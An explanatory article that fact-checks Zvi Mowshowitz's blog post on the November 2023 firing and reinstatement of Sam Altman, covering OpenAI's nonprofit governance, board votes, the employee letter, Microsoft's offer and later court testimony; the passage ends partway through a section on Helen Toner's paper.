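# Zvi Mowshowitz's "OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend" and the firing of Sam Altman

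## The post, its author and how OpenAI was governed in November 2023

*OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* is a blog post that Zvi Mowshowitz published at about 10:30am Eastern time on Monday 20 November 2023, three days after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. It lists, in about forty short points, what had happened since the firing and what was still unclear. At the time, it was unclear who would be running OpenAI by the end of the week. Altman had accepted a job at Microsoft, most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow him there, and the directors had given almost no reasons for firing him. Two days later, Altman had his old job back. Readers can now check much of the list against documents and sworn testimony that came out over the following years, up to 2026.

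Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* and is known to readers mainly for very long roundups of AI news, full of quotations and commentary. He deliberately departed from that style in the facts post, promising to hold back both his interpretation and the usual "endless string of reactions and quotes", and to do his best to stick to compiling the key facts. He opened the list with the question "What do we know for sure, or at least close to sure?" The looser standard of "close to sure" allowed him to include press reports from unnamed sources and some of his own verdicts alongside official announcements and a signed letter.

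The post opens with a pastiche of the Gettysburg Address, the 1863 speech in which Abraham Lincoln asked whether a nation founded on liberty and equality could survive a civil war. Mowshowitz changes Lincoln's "four score and seven years ago" to "approximately four GPTs and seven years ago", referring to OpenAI's series of language models and the organisation's approximate age. He replaces the nation with a corporate entity dedicated to equality in the age of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can reason as people do. The civil war becomes a "great corporate war" to test whether such an entity "can long endure".

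The joke is about the main question of the post. OpenAI's founders had put a charity in charge of a technology company so that the mission would take priority over money if the two ever conflicted. Until that weekend, the arrangement existed only on paper. "What matters is not theory but practice", Mowshowitz wrote, and later in the post he asked directly whether power finally lies with the law and the corporate structure, or with a charismatic leader, the staff and the profit motive.

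### The charity and the companies under it

OpenAI, Inc. was at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure. It was a nonprofit formed in Delaware in December 2015 and exempt from US tax as a charity under section 501(c)(3). Its founding papers are public because it had to file them with California's charity regulator as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The corporation had no shares, and so no shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation dedicated its property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes and barred any private person from profiting from its income.

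OpenAI was a charity and had no shares to sell, but by 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power. In March of that year, *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced a subsidiary that could take outside money on what it called "capped-profit" terms. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it went to the charity. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. The charity's board kept control of the subsidiary.

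By November 2023 there were more layers. OpenAI, Inc. owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, and through it controlled both a holding company and the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC. Max Read, in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, walks through the diagram: the holding company, in which the charity and employees had interests, owned OpenAI Global. Outside investors had interests in the holding company too, while Microsoft held a minority stake in OpenAI Global itself. None of this ownership carried a say over the chief executive. Fortune (2023), which had seen a map of the structure from late 2022, reported that full governance rights lay with the nonprofit. (OpenAI replaced the arrangement in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity is now the OpenAI Foundation, and it controls a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares.)

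In OpenAI Global's operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation". A similar warning appears on the cover of Aestas, LLC's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), which governed an OpenAI-linked company. It says that the duty to the mission comes before any duty to make a profit, and that there may never be a profit. Members of Aestas earned their interests over four years, and the company could require them to withdraw if they left OpenAI's employment, so it seems that staff got the warning as well as outside investors. Mowshowitz's statement that investors knew of "zero obligation to ever turn a profit" is a close paraphrase of these warnings.

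### The bylaws, the directors and the count of votes

The January 2016 bylaws of OpenAI, Inc. made the directors its only members. They elected and removed directors, and only they could amend the bylaws. Nobody outside the board could vote them out, as shareholders can at an ordinary company and members can at some charities. The Economist described the board as "answerable only to itself" in *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

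Those bylaws also allowed the board to remove its chief executive and its chairman in one afternoon. Acting as members, a majority of the directors could remove any director at any time, "with or without cause", by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. Stricter rules applied when they acted as a board. A special meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, and written consent had to be unanimous. Firing the chief executive was a board decision, so the stricter rules applied, but a majority could get round them in two steps. Four of the six directors could first remove the other two without warning. The four would then be the whole board, and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent. The directors may not have followed exactly this sequence, but the bylaws permitted it without any notice to Altman.

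The removal clause could have changed after 2016. The 2016 bylaws allow at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the directors had probably amended the bylaws by then. The Economist was still using the 2016 version in November 2023.

On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman as chief executive, Greg Brockman as president and board chairman, and Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist. The other three were independent directors. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur with a post at the think tank RAND. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. "OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend" lists only four directors because it gives the board as it stood once Altman and Brockman were off it.

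The three independent directors needed a fourth vote for a majority of the six-member board, and Sutskever gave it to them. "Four to two" is a headcount rather than a recorded tally, since the four left Brockman out of the meeting.

At the start of 2023 the same four people would have lost. John Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, pieced the membership together from tax filings and archived web pages, and his record gives nine directors at that point. Three of them left within about seven months:

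- Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped down in January, though the news came out only in March. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, because his venture capital firm was backing companies that bought OpenAI's tools, Malay Mail (2023) reported. Unnamed people later told a different story in Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023): Altman had asked him to go, and had insisted on it.
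- Shivon Zilis resigned on 23 March and gave no public reason.
- Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, resigned on 13 July to run for president.

A majority is five on a board of nine or eight, and four on a board of seven. The four directors could therefore have outvoted everyone else from the day Zilis left, and Hurd's departure widened the margin. Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. Blocking it by vote would have required two of them to stay and side with Altman, but one might still have made a difference by persuading Sutskever to change his mind or by warning Altman.

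OpenAI filled none of the three seats. The directors had been feuding for more than a year, partly over who should fill those seats, according to press reports that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) summarised that week.

### Was the board independent?

Hurd's departure also left the board evenly divided between staff and outsiders. Mowshowitz wrote that a 501(c)(3) board usually "must have a majority of people not employed by the company". OpenAI had instead said that a majority had no stake in the company, which was true because Altman had "zero equity".

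The first half of this misstates the law that governed OpenAI, though it is close to ordinary good practice. Section 501(c)(3) restricts a charity's purposes, private gain and political activity, but doesn't limit how many directors may be on the payroll. The Internal Revenue Service asks charities each year how many of their directors are independent, but prescribes no minimum. Delaware corporation law has no quota either. It applies to nonprofits without shares in largely the same way as to businesses, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explains, and imposes duties of care and loyalty on each director. OpenAI's own bylaws barred staff only from the audit committee. After Elon Musk left in February 2018, by Loeber's account, at least half of a four-person board worked at OpenAI.

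California does have a rule like the one Mowshowitz describes. Under section 5227 of its Corporations Code, no more than 49 per cent of a public benefit corporation's directors may be people it pays or their close relatives. The rule covers charities incorporated in California. OpenAI, Inc. had its offices there but was incorporated in Delaware.

The second half holds up better, although it combines two different statements. One was a rule about directors' financial stakes. In 2019 OpenAI said that only a minority of directors could hold stakes at any one time, and that only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Fortune's report that no director could hold a financial interest is inconsistent with this. Assuming that Brockman and Sutskever held equity, as OpenAI's employees generally did, two of the six directors had a stake. Altman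 had none; if he had, there would have been three, which is not a minority, and OpenAI would have broken its own rule.

The other statement was about the board's independence. In May 2023, Altman said in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* that the board "remains majority independent". Hurd was still a director then, so outsiders held four of the seven seats and the claim was true on any reading. OpenAI (2023) repeated it in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* on the day of the firing, when Altman and Brockman were off the board and outsiders held three of the four seats. In the four months between Hurd's resignation and the firing, the board had three employees and three outsiders, so the claim was true only if Altman himself counted as independent. The announcement used the phrase "independent directors" only for D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Mowshowitz's version is a sensible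 guess at how OpenAI could have reconciled its claim with the evenly split board, but OpenAI did not give that explanation in either statement. No law required an independent majority, which Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's later restructuring, lists as a "commitment".

"Zero equity" also needs qualifying. Altman held no shares directly, but he had a stake in the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had a stake in OpenAI. *Y Combinator's Stake in OpenAI (0.6%?)* (2026) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus's guess that this indirect holding might be worth tens of millions of dollars. Altman was also the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other AI companies and had $175 million in commitments by May 2023. Axios (2024) reported this three months after the crisis, with OpenAI's explanation that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start.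 The fund was not equity in OpenAI, so it does not contradict the facts post, but it shows that a director can have significant interests beyond his shareholdings.

Loeber made a similar argument against the outside directors. D'Angelo was building Poe, a chatbot platform that partly relied on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, so he argued that they were likely to vote together. D'Angelo's tie is the more serious, since it gave him a commercial interest in what OpenAI did next. OpenAI's published tests of independence covered only stakes in OpenAI, so neither tie counted under them.

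### The six days

Most of the dates and times below come from Mowshowitz, and those after Monday morning from Read. Times are Eastern.

- Friday 17 November: the board fires Altman in a video call, removes Brockman as chairman and makes the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Brockman resigns.
- Saturday 18 November: investors, staff and Microsoft press for Altman's return. A first deadline for the directors to resign passes.
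- Sunday 19 November: Altman visits OpenAI's offices for talks, and a second deadline passes. Late that night the board hires Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft says at 2:53am that Altman and Brockman will join it. At 8:15am Sutskever publicly regrets his part in the firing, and he signs the employee letter telling the board to resign. Mowshowitz publishes the facts post.
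- Tuesday 21 November: Altman negotiates with the board again, chiefly through D'Angelo.
- Wednesday 22 November (still late Tuesday in California): OpenAI announces Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Mowshowitz publishes his interpretation, "OpenAI: The Battle of the Board".

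## What the post took from public statements and signed documents

The best-supported items in the facts post come from the board's announcement, posts on X by the people involved, and the employee letter, all of which were public by Monday morning. Mowshowitz quoted most of these texts accurately and at length. In the surrounding details, he got a time and a job title wrong and left out an event.

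### The announcement

The board gave its whole case for firing Altman in two sentences of OpenAI's announcement. It said that a "deliberative review process" had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work, and that it no longer had confidence in him.

The phrase could mean that Altman lied or that he left things out. "Consistently" suggests a pattern rather than one deception, and the complaint covers only what he told the directors, not what he told investors or the public. The announcement gives no example, subject or date, and doesn't allege a crime, financial misconduct or an unsafe product. The only harm it names is to oversight, since directors can't properly supervise a chief executive if they can't rely on what he tells them.

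Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, was more definite in a message to staff the next day. He said the firing was not a response to "malfeasance" or anything to do with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Lightcap wasn't a director, and he later signed the employee letter, so his message is evidence of what the executives had understood after a day of asking. On Sunday night, the directors wrote in a memo to staff, seen by The New York Times, that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The facts post mentions neither document.

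According to the post, the board fired Altman at 3:28pm, which is probably when the announcement went out. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) reproduces Brockman's timeline, in which Altman joined a video call at 3pm Eastern (noon in California) and Sutskever told him he was fired. Sutskever texted Brockman at 3:19pm and sent him a call link at 3:23pm. OpenAI published its announcement "around the same time". Altman therefore learned of his firing about half an hour before the time given in the post.

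The post also says that Microsoft got one minute of warning, which Axios had reported from an unnamed source. Court documents that GeekWire reviewed suggest that Microsoft's leaders knew earlier. Murati, whom the board had told on Thursday night, called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, which would be roughly 40 minutes before the announcement. It was still too late for Microsoft to influence the decision.

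The time of the announcement may also explain why accounts differ on Microsoft's share price. Mowshowitz reports that the shares were down 1 per cent after hours on Friday, while other accounts give a fall of nearly 3 per cent. The stock market closes at 4pm, so an after-hours figure leaves out the first half hour of trading after the news.

### Brockman's resignation

The announcement said that Brockman would step down as chairman and "remain in his role at the company". Its list of directors left him out, but it did not say outright that he was losing his board seat. Brockman wrote that he learned on the 3:23pm call that he was off the board but "vital to the company".

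The facts post says that the directors kept Greg Brockman out of the call with Altman, and it reprints the employee letter, which says that they removed him from the board. The post has no item on his resignation. Fortune (2023) reported that he wrote "Based on today's news, I quit" in a note to staff on the evening of the firing, and also posted the note on X. *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023), which appeared at 8:22pm, less than five hours after the announcement, quotes him as "super proud" of what they had built since starting in his apartment eight years earlier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and a handful of other researchers had also resigned by the end of the night.

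The omission makes later items in the post harder to follow. Murati tries to rehire Brockman and Microsoft recruits him, although his departure is not listed earlier. The Friday resignations are also useful evidence about the employee letter, because they show that some senior people were willing to leave before Microsoft had publicly offered them anything.

### Murati, Shear and the word "specific"

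The board announced Murati as interim chief executive with "the utmost confidence in her ability", and replaced her two days later, while she was trying to bring Altman back. Mowshowitz calls her successor, Emmett Shear, "the new CEO", but Shear wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) that he had taken the job on an interim basis. His plan for his first 30 days included hiring an independent investigator to report on the events leading up to his appointment.

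Shear posted his note at 4:01am Eastern on Monday, according to an archived copy of Shear (2023). That was over an hour after Microsoft said it was hiring Altman, although the facts post lists the two events in the opposite order. In a postscript, Shear said he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job. He wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He also said he would not have taken the job if the board had not supported selling OpenAI's models.

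Mowshowitz quoted the postscript without comment. Readers on the forum LessWrong, where he also publishes his posts, argued about the word "specific". One thought that Shear would have left the word out if he could, so safety must have played some part. Others suggested that the disagreement had been general, that the directors each had different motives, or that the board had misled Shear.

A single adjective in a note written at one in the morning, California time, is weak evidence for the suspicious reading, and "completely different" counts against it. But the readers were right that Shear's sentence doesn't rule out a role for safety. If a chief executive gave his board false information about a safety review, the directors might fire him because they no longer trusted him, and could honestly say that they had no disagreement with him about safety. Shear's sentence is hard to reconcile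 with a dispute over, say, whether to release a particular model, but it is compatible with such a loss of trust.

Shear may not have known much more than he wrote. By Tuesday he was reportedly telling people that he would leave unless the board clearly explained the firing to him in writing, according to Read. He probably would not have asked for that if he had received a full explanation on Sunday. Fortune (2023) reported that when Altman returned, Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result" after, by his count, about 72 hours of work, and called it the path that "maximized safety".

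### The Microsoft offer

Nadella posted at 2:53am that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear, and that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would be joining Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Mowshowitz reproduced the post in full, along with Altman's reply ("the mission continues"), and noted that Brockman had confirmed the news. He recorded the three men's statements accurately, but neither Altman nor Brockman ever started work at Microsoft.

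The Microsoft job was a fallback that was no longer needed once the board agreed to take Altman back, but Microsoft had prepared seriously for it. Documents from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, show that by Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. They could file them as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Nadella sent Altman the details, and Altman replied "kk". GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated the cost of taking on OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a higher figure from Nadella's trial testimony, an offer of up to $29 billion.

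Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that seeing them go to a competitor would have been worse. In court in May 2026 he said he had not wanted them to start a separate company or "get picked off by these recruiters", according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). On Tuesday 21 November, the day after announcing the hire, he was texting with Altman about who should sit on OpenAI's next board, and he and Scott rejected some of the names. Mowshowitz had written that nobody knew what leverage Microsoft was using. Part of the answer is that Microsoft, though it had no seat on the board, gave Altman somewhere else to go and had a say in choosing the new directors. Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement.

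Nadella also testified that he never got a clear answer from the directors about the specifics of their decision. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reported that he thought "jealousies" might have played a part and that he called the episode "amateur city". Nadella had an interest in making the board look inept, because Microsoft was a defendant in the case and Musk accused it of helping OpenAI's leaders betray the charity. But the employee letter also complained about missing evidence, and so, reportedly, did Shear, whom the directors themselves had chosen.

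### Sutskever's change of mind

On Friday afternoon Sutskever defended the firing at an all-staff meeting. When someone suggested it was a coup, he answered that the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". Mowshowitz quotes this and then writes that "other than that, the board said nothing in public", but Sutskever was speaking to employees, and The Information published his words from a transcript. On Sunday night he and the other three directors signed the memo to staff, which called the firing the only way to defend OpenAI's mission.

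By 8:15am on Monday, Sutskever had reversed himself. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", he wrote, adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. The facts post quotes the statement word for word. Sutskever regretted what he had done and the damage to the company, but he did not say that the board had been wrong about Altman or that Altman had been candid.

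Sutskever's later testimony fits this narrow reading. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that when he was asked at the trial why he had changed sides, he said he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary" (a last desperate attempt). Musk's lawyer had raised a less flattering explanation in October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows him asking whether, on the Saturday after the firing, Sutskever was worried about losing his OpenAI equity. Sutskever said he was not, and his own lawyer stopped him from saying what he thought it was worth. A personal appeal may also have moved him. Read writes that Brockman's wife, Anna, begged him in tears at the office on Sunday night to change his mind. Sutskever had officiated at the Brockmans' wedding.

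### The employee letter

In their letter, OpenAI employees accused the board of lacking the competence to oversee the company and of endangering it by how they fired Altman and removed Brockman. They said the directors had negotiated in bad faith, replaced Murati against the company's interests, and "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. The employees wanted every current director to resign, two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", to join the board, and Altman and Brockman to return.

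The letter did not say that the allegations against Altman were false. Murati signed it first and Sutskever twelfth, which makes its complaint about evidence odd. Sutskever, whose own resignation the letter demanded, had already sent the independent directors a 52-page memo against Altman, and he testified that most of its screenshots came from Murati. The complaint may still have been accurate, because it concerned the evidence the board had given the executives, not the evidence the board had.

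The signatories first write that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, which does not commit them to leaving. Two sentences later, they write that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board meets their demands. Mowshowitz fairly summarizes this as a threat to move to Microsoft. The mass departure never happened, although the board met only some of the demands. D'Angelo kept his board seat, and Altman returned as chief executive without regaining his.

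Mowshowitz first reported that 505 of 770 employees, or 66 per cent, had signed the letter, and added that the number was later said to be about 650, or 84 per cent. After he published, it rose to a final count of about 745, or 97 per cent. Fortune (2023) gave the number of staff as 700 rather than 770, so percentages in the early coverage vary. The facts post reproduces only the first twelve names on the letter, so its readers could not check the total.

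A count that high shows that the board had lost the staff's support for its handling of the firing. It is much weaker evidence of whether they believed Altman had been honest with the directors, which few of them were in a position to know. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close within weeks and would let employees sell some of their shares. It went ahead after Altman returned. Mowshowitz lists the sale and the letter separately and doesn't connect them.

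Signing also carried little risk. Nobody had to resign that day, and the more people signed, the less likely it was that anyone would have to. For the last few hundred, refusing may have been the harder choice. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had been on the losing side and could not say how many signed for that reason, but her account is a reason not to treat the 97 per cent figure as the result of a free vote. The motives were not all financial, since Brockman and the researchers who left on Friday gave up their jobs before there was a letter to sign.

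The directors had to take the threat seriously, whether or not the signatories would have carried it out. Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission, Luciano-Adams reported.

### "Consistent with the mission"

The most damaging line in the letter claimed that the board had privately told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission".

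Sutskever confirmed under oath that Toner, rather than the board as a whole, had said something very like this. The executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He said his answer at that point was "definitely 'No'", though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

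Mowshowitz printed the charge without comment in the facts post. Two days later, in "OpenAI: The Battle of the Board", he argued that people had misrepresented it. On his reading, Toner did not want OpenAI destroyed, but meant that the end of OpenAI in its existing form might be better for the mission if the only alternative was Altman in full control and moving ahead without enough care for safety.

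The testimony supports him that Toner was answering an ultimatum, which the letter left out. It doesn't show that she gave the reasoning he supplies for her. Her answer was defensible as a statement about OpenAI's purpose. The mission was for artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity, and OpenAI's charter said that the organisation would also consider it fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve that. The company's survival was a means to that end. But her answer was a serious mistake when given to executives who were trying to keep the company together, because within days it was in a letter that nearly all of their staff had signed.

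## What the post took from unnamed sources, and what it judged for itself

Hardly anyone involved in the weekend's negotiations would speak on the record, so Mowshowitz relied on news reports that quoted unnamed people. Most of what he took from them turned out to be right. But many of those people were on Altman's side, and the post has much less about what the directors were doing.

### The warnings and the negotiations

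The claim that Microsoft got one minute of warning came from a single person who spoke to Axios. Murati had called Nadella earlier than that, so the figure was too low, but GeekWire independently confirmed that Microsoft learned of the firing only "shortly before" the announcement. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

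The item about Murati hearing on Thursday night came from a named source, Brockman, who wrote that she "found out the night prior". A document from *Musk v. Altman* fits his account. According to Field, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, the four directors signed Altman's termination on Thursday 16 November, the day before the Friday afternoon call, and the document named Murati as interim chief executive.

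Mowshowitz wrote that the directors "were given two 5pm Pacific deadlines" to resign, but he did not say who set them. A source close to Altman said that Altman did. On Saturday, The Verge (2023), citing a source close to him, reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and take Altman back, but then wavered and missed a deadline after which many staff planned to quit. The next day, *It's the endgame for Sam Altman's potential return to OpenAI* (2023) reported that Altman had set the same deadline again.

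It also explained that the hearts OpenAI staff posted in reply to Altman's "I love the openai team so much" were meant to show how many people would follow him to a new company. Mowshowitz lists the hearts without this explanation, so they look like simple affection. Fortune (2023) noted that it was unclear whether anyone resigned when the first deadline passed. In the follow-up post, Mowshowitz remarked that Altman had let several deadlines pass without losing credibility, and that the press had consistently reported the message his team wanted to send.

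Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported for Bloomberg, in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*, that the talks had stalled over the new board by Sunday afternoon. The directors had still not formally resigned and were vetting successors. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was expected to join, and some of those involved thought a Microsoft executive might too. Bloomberg also reported that Altman's return depended on the board clearing him of wrongdoing. Mowshowitz pointed out that clearing Altman could be legally dangerous for directors who had just accused him of a lack of candour.

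Text messages shown at the trial confirm the dispute over seats. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work. In another, he asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". This supports the reports that they had considered reinstating him, though it is only his account of their position. In the messages that Field quotes, Altman also worries that the board was preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him, but none of them mentions a statement clearing him. Microsoft's leaders later turned down candidates including Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, who drew a "strong, strong no" from Scott, GeekWire reported.

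Bloomberg was also right that Murati planned to rehire Altman and Brockman, a report Mowshowitz timed at 11:16pm on Sunday. In the texts, Altman asked her whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and she said yes. The directors may have had another reason to replace her, since Toner testified that Murati did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision.

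The facts post leaves out much of what the directors did that weekend. Before hiring Shear, they reportedly offered the job to Nat Friedman, former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, and Alex Wang, head of the data company Scale AI. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by people who had left OpenAI. Sutskever testified in 2025 that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership under this proposal, but he didn't know which side had suggested it. He was "very unhappy" about it, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. So when Toner told the executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, she may have been thinking that others could carry on its work.

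### "We do know"

The post's weakest item is its account of the board's objections to Altman, which opens with one of the post's most confident phrases but gives no source. Mowshowitz said that nobody outside knew what all the clashes between Altman and the board had been about, then wrote, "We do know the board felt Altman was moving too quickly". He added that the directors thought Altman had too little concern for safety and too much interest in consumer products, and was founding other companies at the same time.

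One reader asked whether anybody had proof, since the claims were plausible but had "basically nothing concrete" behind them. Another quoted the staff memo in which Lightcap denied that the firing had anything to do with OpenAI's safety practices, and noted that this, if true, would rule out many of the possible reasons.

The memo doesn't directly contradict Mowshowitz, because he was describing earlier disagreements and Lightcap was describing the reason for the firing. A board can think its chief executive is moving too fast and still fire him for something else. But people read the post to find out why the board had fired Altman, and many would have taken the item as an answer. Mowshowitz should at least have told them that OpenAI's chief operating officer had denied that this was the reason.

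He probably got the claim from the press. Chang and colleagues had written that Altman's push for products and customers "ran headlong into board member concerns" about safety, but they did not attribute that sentence to anyone, even an unnamed source. The Atlantic's reporters Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described a similar split within the company. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought their article strongly supported the theory that the split had led to the firing. But a split within the company is only indirect evidence of what the directors thought. The closest the facts post comes to a statement from a director is D'Angelo's remark to Forbes in January 2023, ten months before the firing, that OpenAI would never become one of the five biggest technology companies. That remark was not a criticism of Altman. The post could accurately have attributed the claim to press reports.

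*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's later testimony about the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed models before release. She said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its review. Her testimony connects safety to the firing through a complaint about his honesty, which is closer to the OpenAI board's own wording than to the claim that he was moving too quickly.

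### The rumours of a secret breakthrough

Mowshowitz was more careful with the rumour that OpenAI had secretly built something much more capable than its public models, possibly a system called Gobi, and that this had led to the firing. He reported the speculation but added that "we have no concrete evidence of that".

Mowshowitz placed the rumour next to a remark by Altman, who said he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed forward "the frontier of discovery", most recently in the past couple of weeks. The facts post dates the remark to 16 October, but according to GeekWire, Altman made it on 16 November, the day before his firing. The correct date helps to explain why the rumour spread.

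One reader suggested why a breakthrough could have divided the board. OpenAI's rules let the directors decide when the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft, its biggest commercial partner, had a licence only for technology from before that point. Calling a new model AGI would therefore have excluded it from Microsoft's licence. The theory was coherent, but nobody produced evidence of such a dispute.

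A more specific version appeared on 22 November, when Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") that some people at the company thought might be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. The system could reportedly solve grade-school mathematics problems, and concerns about it reportedly reached the board shortly before the firing. Later evidence has not supported this explanation. Field summarises the alleged reasons that had emerged by the 2026 trial as a pattern of lying or omission by Altman, including about safety processes, his ownership of the startup fund and the release of products such as ChatGPT, and does not list a secret discovery among them.

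### Judgements among the facts

Mowshowitz had promised to hold back his interpretation, but several items in his list are opinions. He wrote that he was "willing to outright say" that the removal was badly planned and "massively botched". The facts he listed support this well. Within three days the directors had lost the confidence of the interim chief executive they had chosen, most of the staff, and Sutskever, who had voted with them. Sutskever later testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

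Mowshowitz's argument for this verdict is less convincing. He wrote that either the directors had good reasons and needed to share them, or they had none. They could also have had good reasons that they couldn't share without legal risk or exposing the people who had complained. He allowed for some of this two days later, when he suggested that the directors had many small examples of dishonesty and no single decisive one, so any explanation would have looked weak. The silence still did them a lot of harm. One reader compared them to someone who sets off the fire sprinklers and won't say where the fire was. Other people will understandably want to stop that person from being able to do it again.

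Mowshowitz also judged that Altman was "very good at power games" and had played his hand very well. By Monday morning, Altman had the support of most of the staff and a job offer from Microsoft, but he had not got OpenAI back, so that judgment was slightly early. The trial texts show that he had less control than it implies. Fortune (2026) reported that on Sunday night he asked Murati whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she replied "Sam this is very bad". The directors didn't want him in their meeting, and he offered to "just walk away if that helps". His political skill surely mattered, but so did Microsoft's money and the directors' refusal to explain themselves.

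Mowshowitz, who said that he knew a bit about Shear, called him "a truly excellent pick" if the board needed an outsider who took existential risk seriously. The post shows that Shear met that condition, since he favoured slowing down AI development and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5 and 50 per cent. The immediate problem was a staff in revolt, and the post has almost nothing on whether he could win them over, although Mowshowitz did warn that the job might be impossible. Murati described Shear to Altman as "rando twitch guy", but people who already knew of him were enthusiastic, and one reader had wanted to email him on the Friday to suggest that he try for the job.

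The facts better support the statement that the conflict was not purely between people who feared AI and people who wanted to speed it up. Altman had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI and had spoken to Congress about the danger, and OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4.

His remaining verdicts go further beyond the evidence. Mowshowitz called the affair "a disaster" because investors and founders were saying it would permanently discredit concern about AI safety, along with effective altruism, the charitable movement to which many of those concerned belonged. He noted that they said this every week, but found it far louder and more credible this time. Three days of angry posts were little evidence of whether the damage would last. He also wrote that "based on what we know, there are no villains". He knew very little about why the directors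 had acted or what Altman had told them, so he was choosing to think well of everyone until more came out.

### Toner's paper and who started the fight

Mowshowitz criticized Altman much more harshly in a follow-up post two days later. He still thought Altman sincerely believed his way was best for everyone, but accused him of seeking full personal control of OpenAI. He argued that Altman had started the fight in October 2023 by trying to remove Toner from the board.

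On this account, the pretext was *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. It discussed costly signals, actions that show an organisation's intentions because they would be hard to fake. The paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic in this respect and said ChatGPT had set off a race among AI companies. The New York Times reported on 21 November that Altman had emailed colleagues to say he had reprimanded Toner. He thought the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the company. According to one person involved, senior leaders including Sutskever then discussed whether to remove her.

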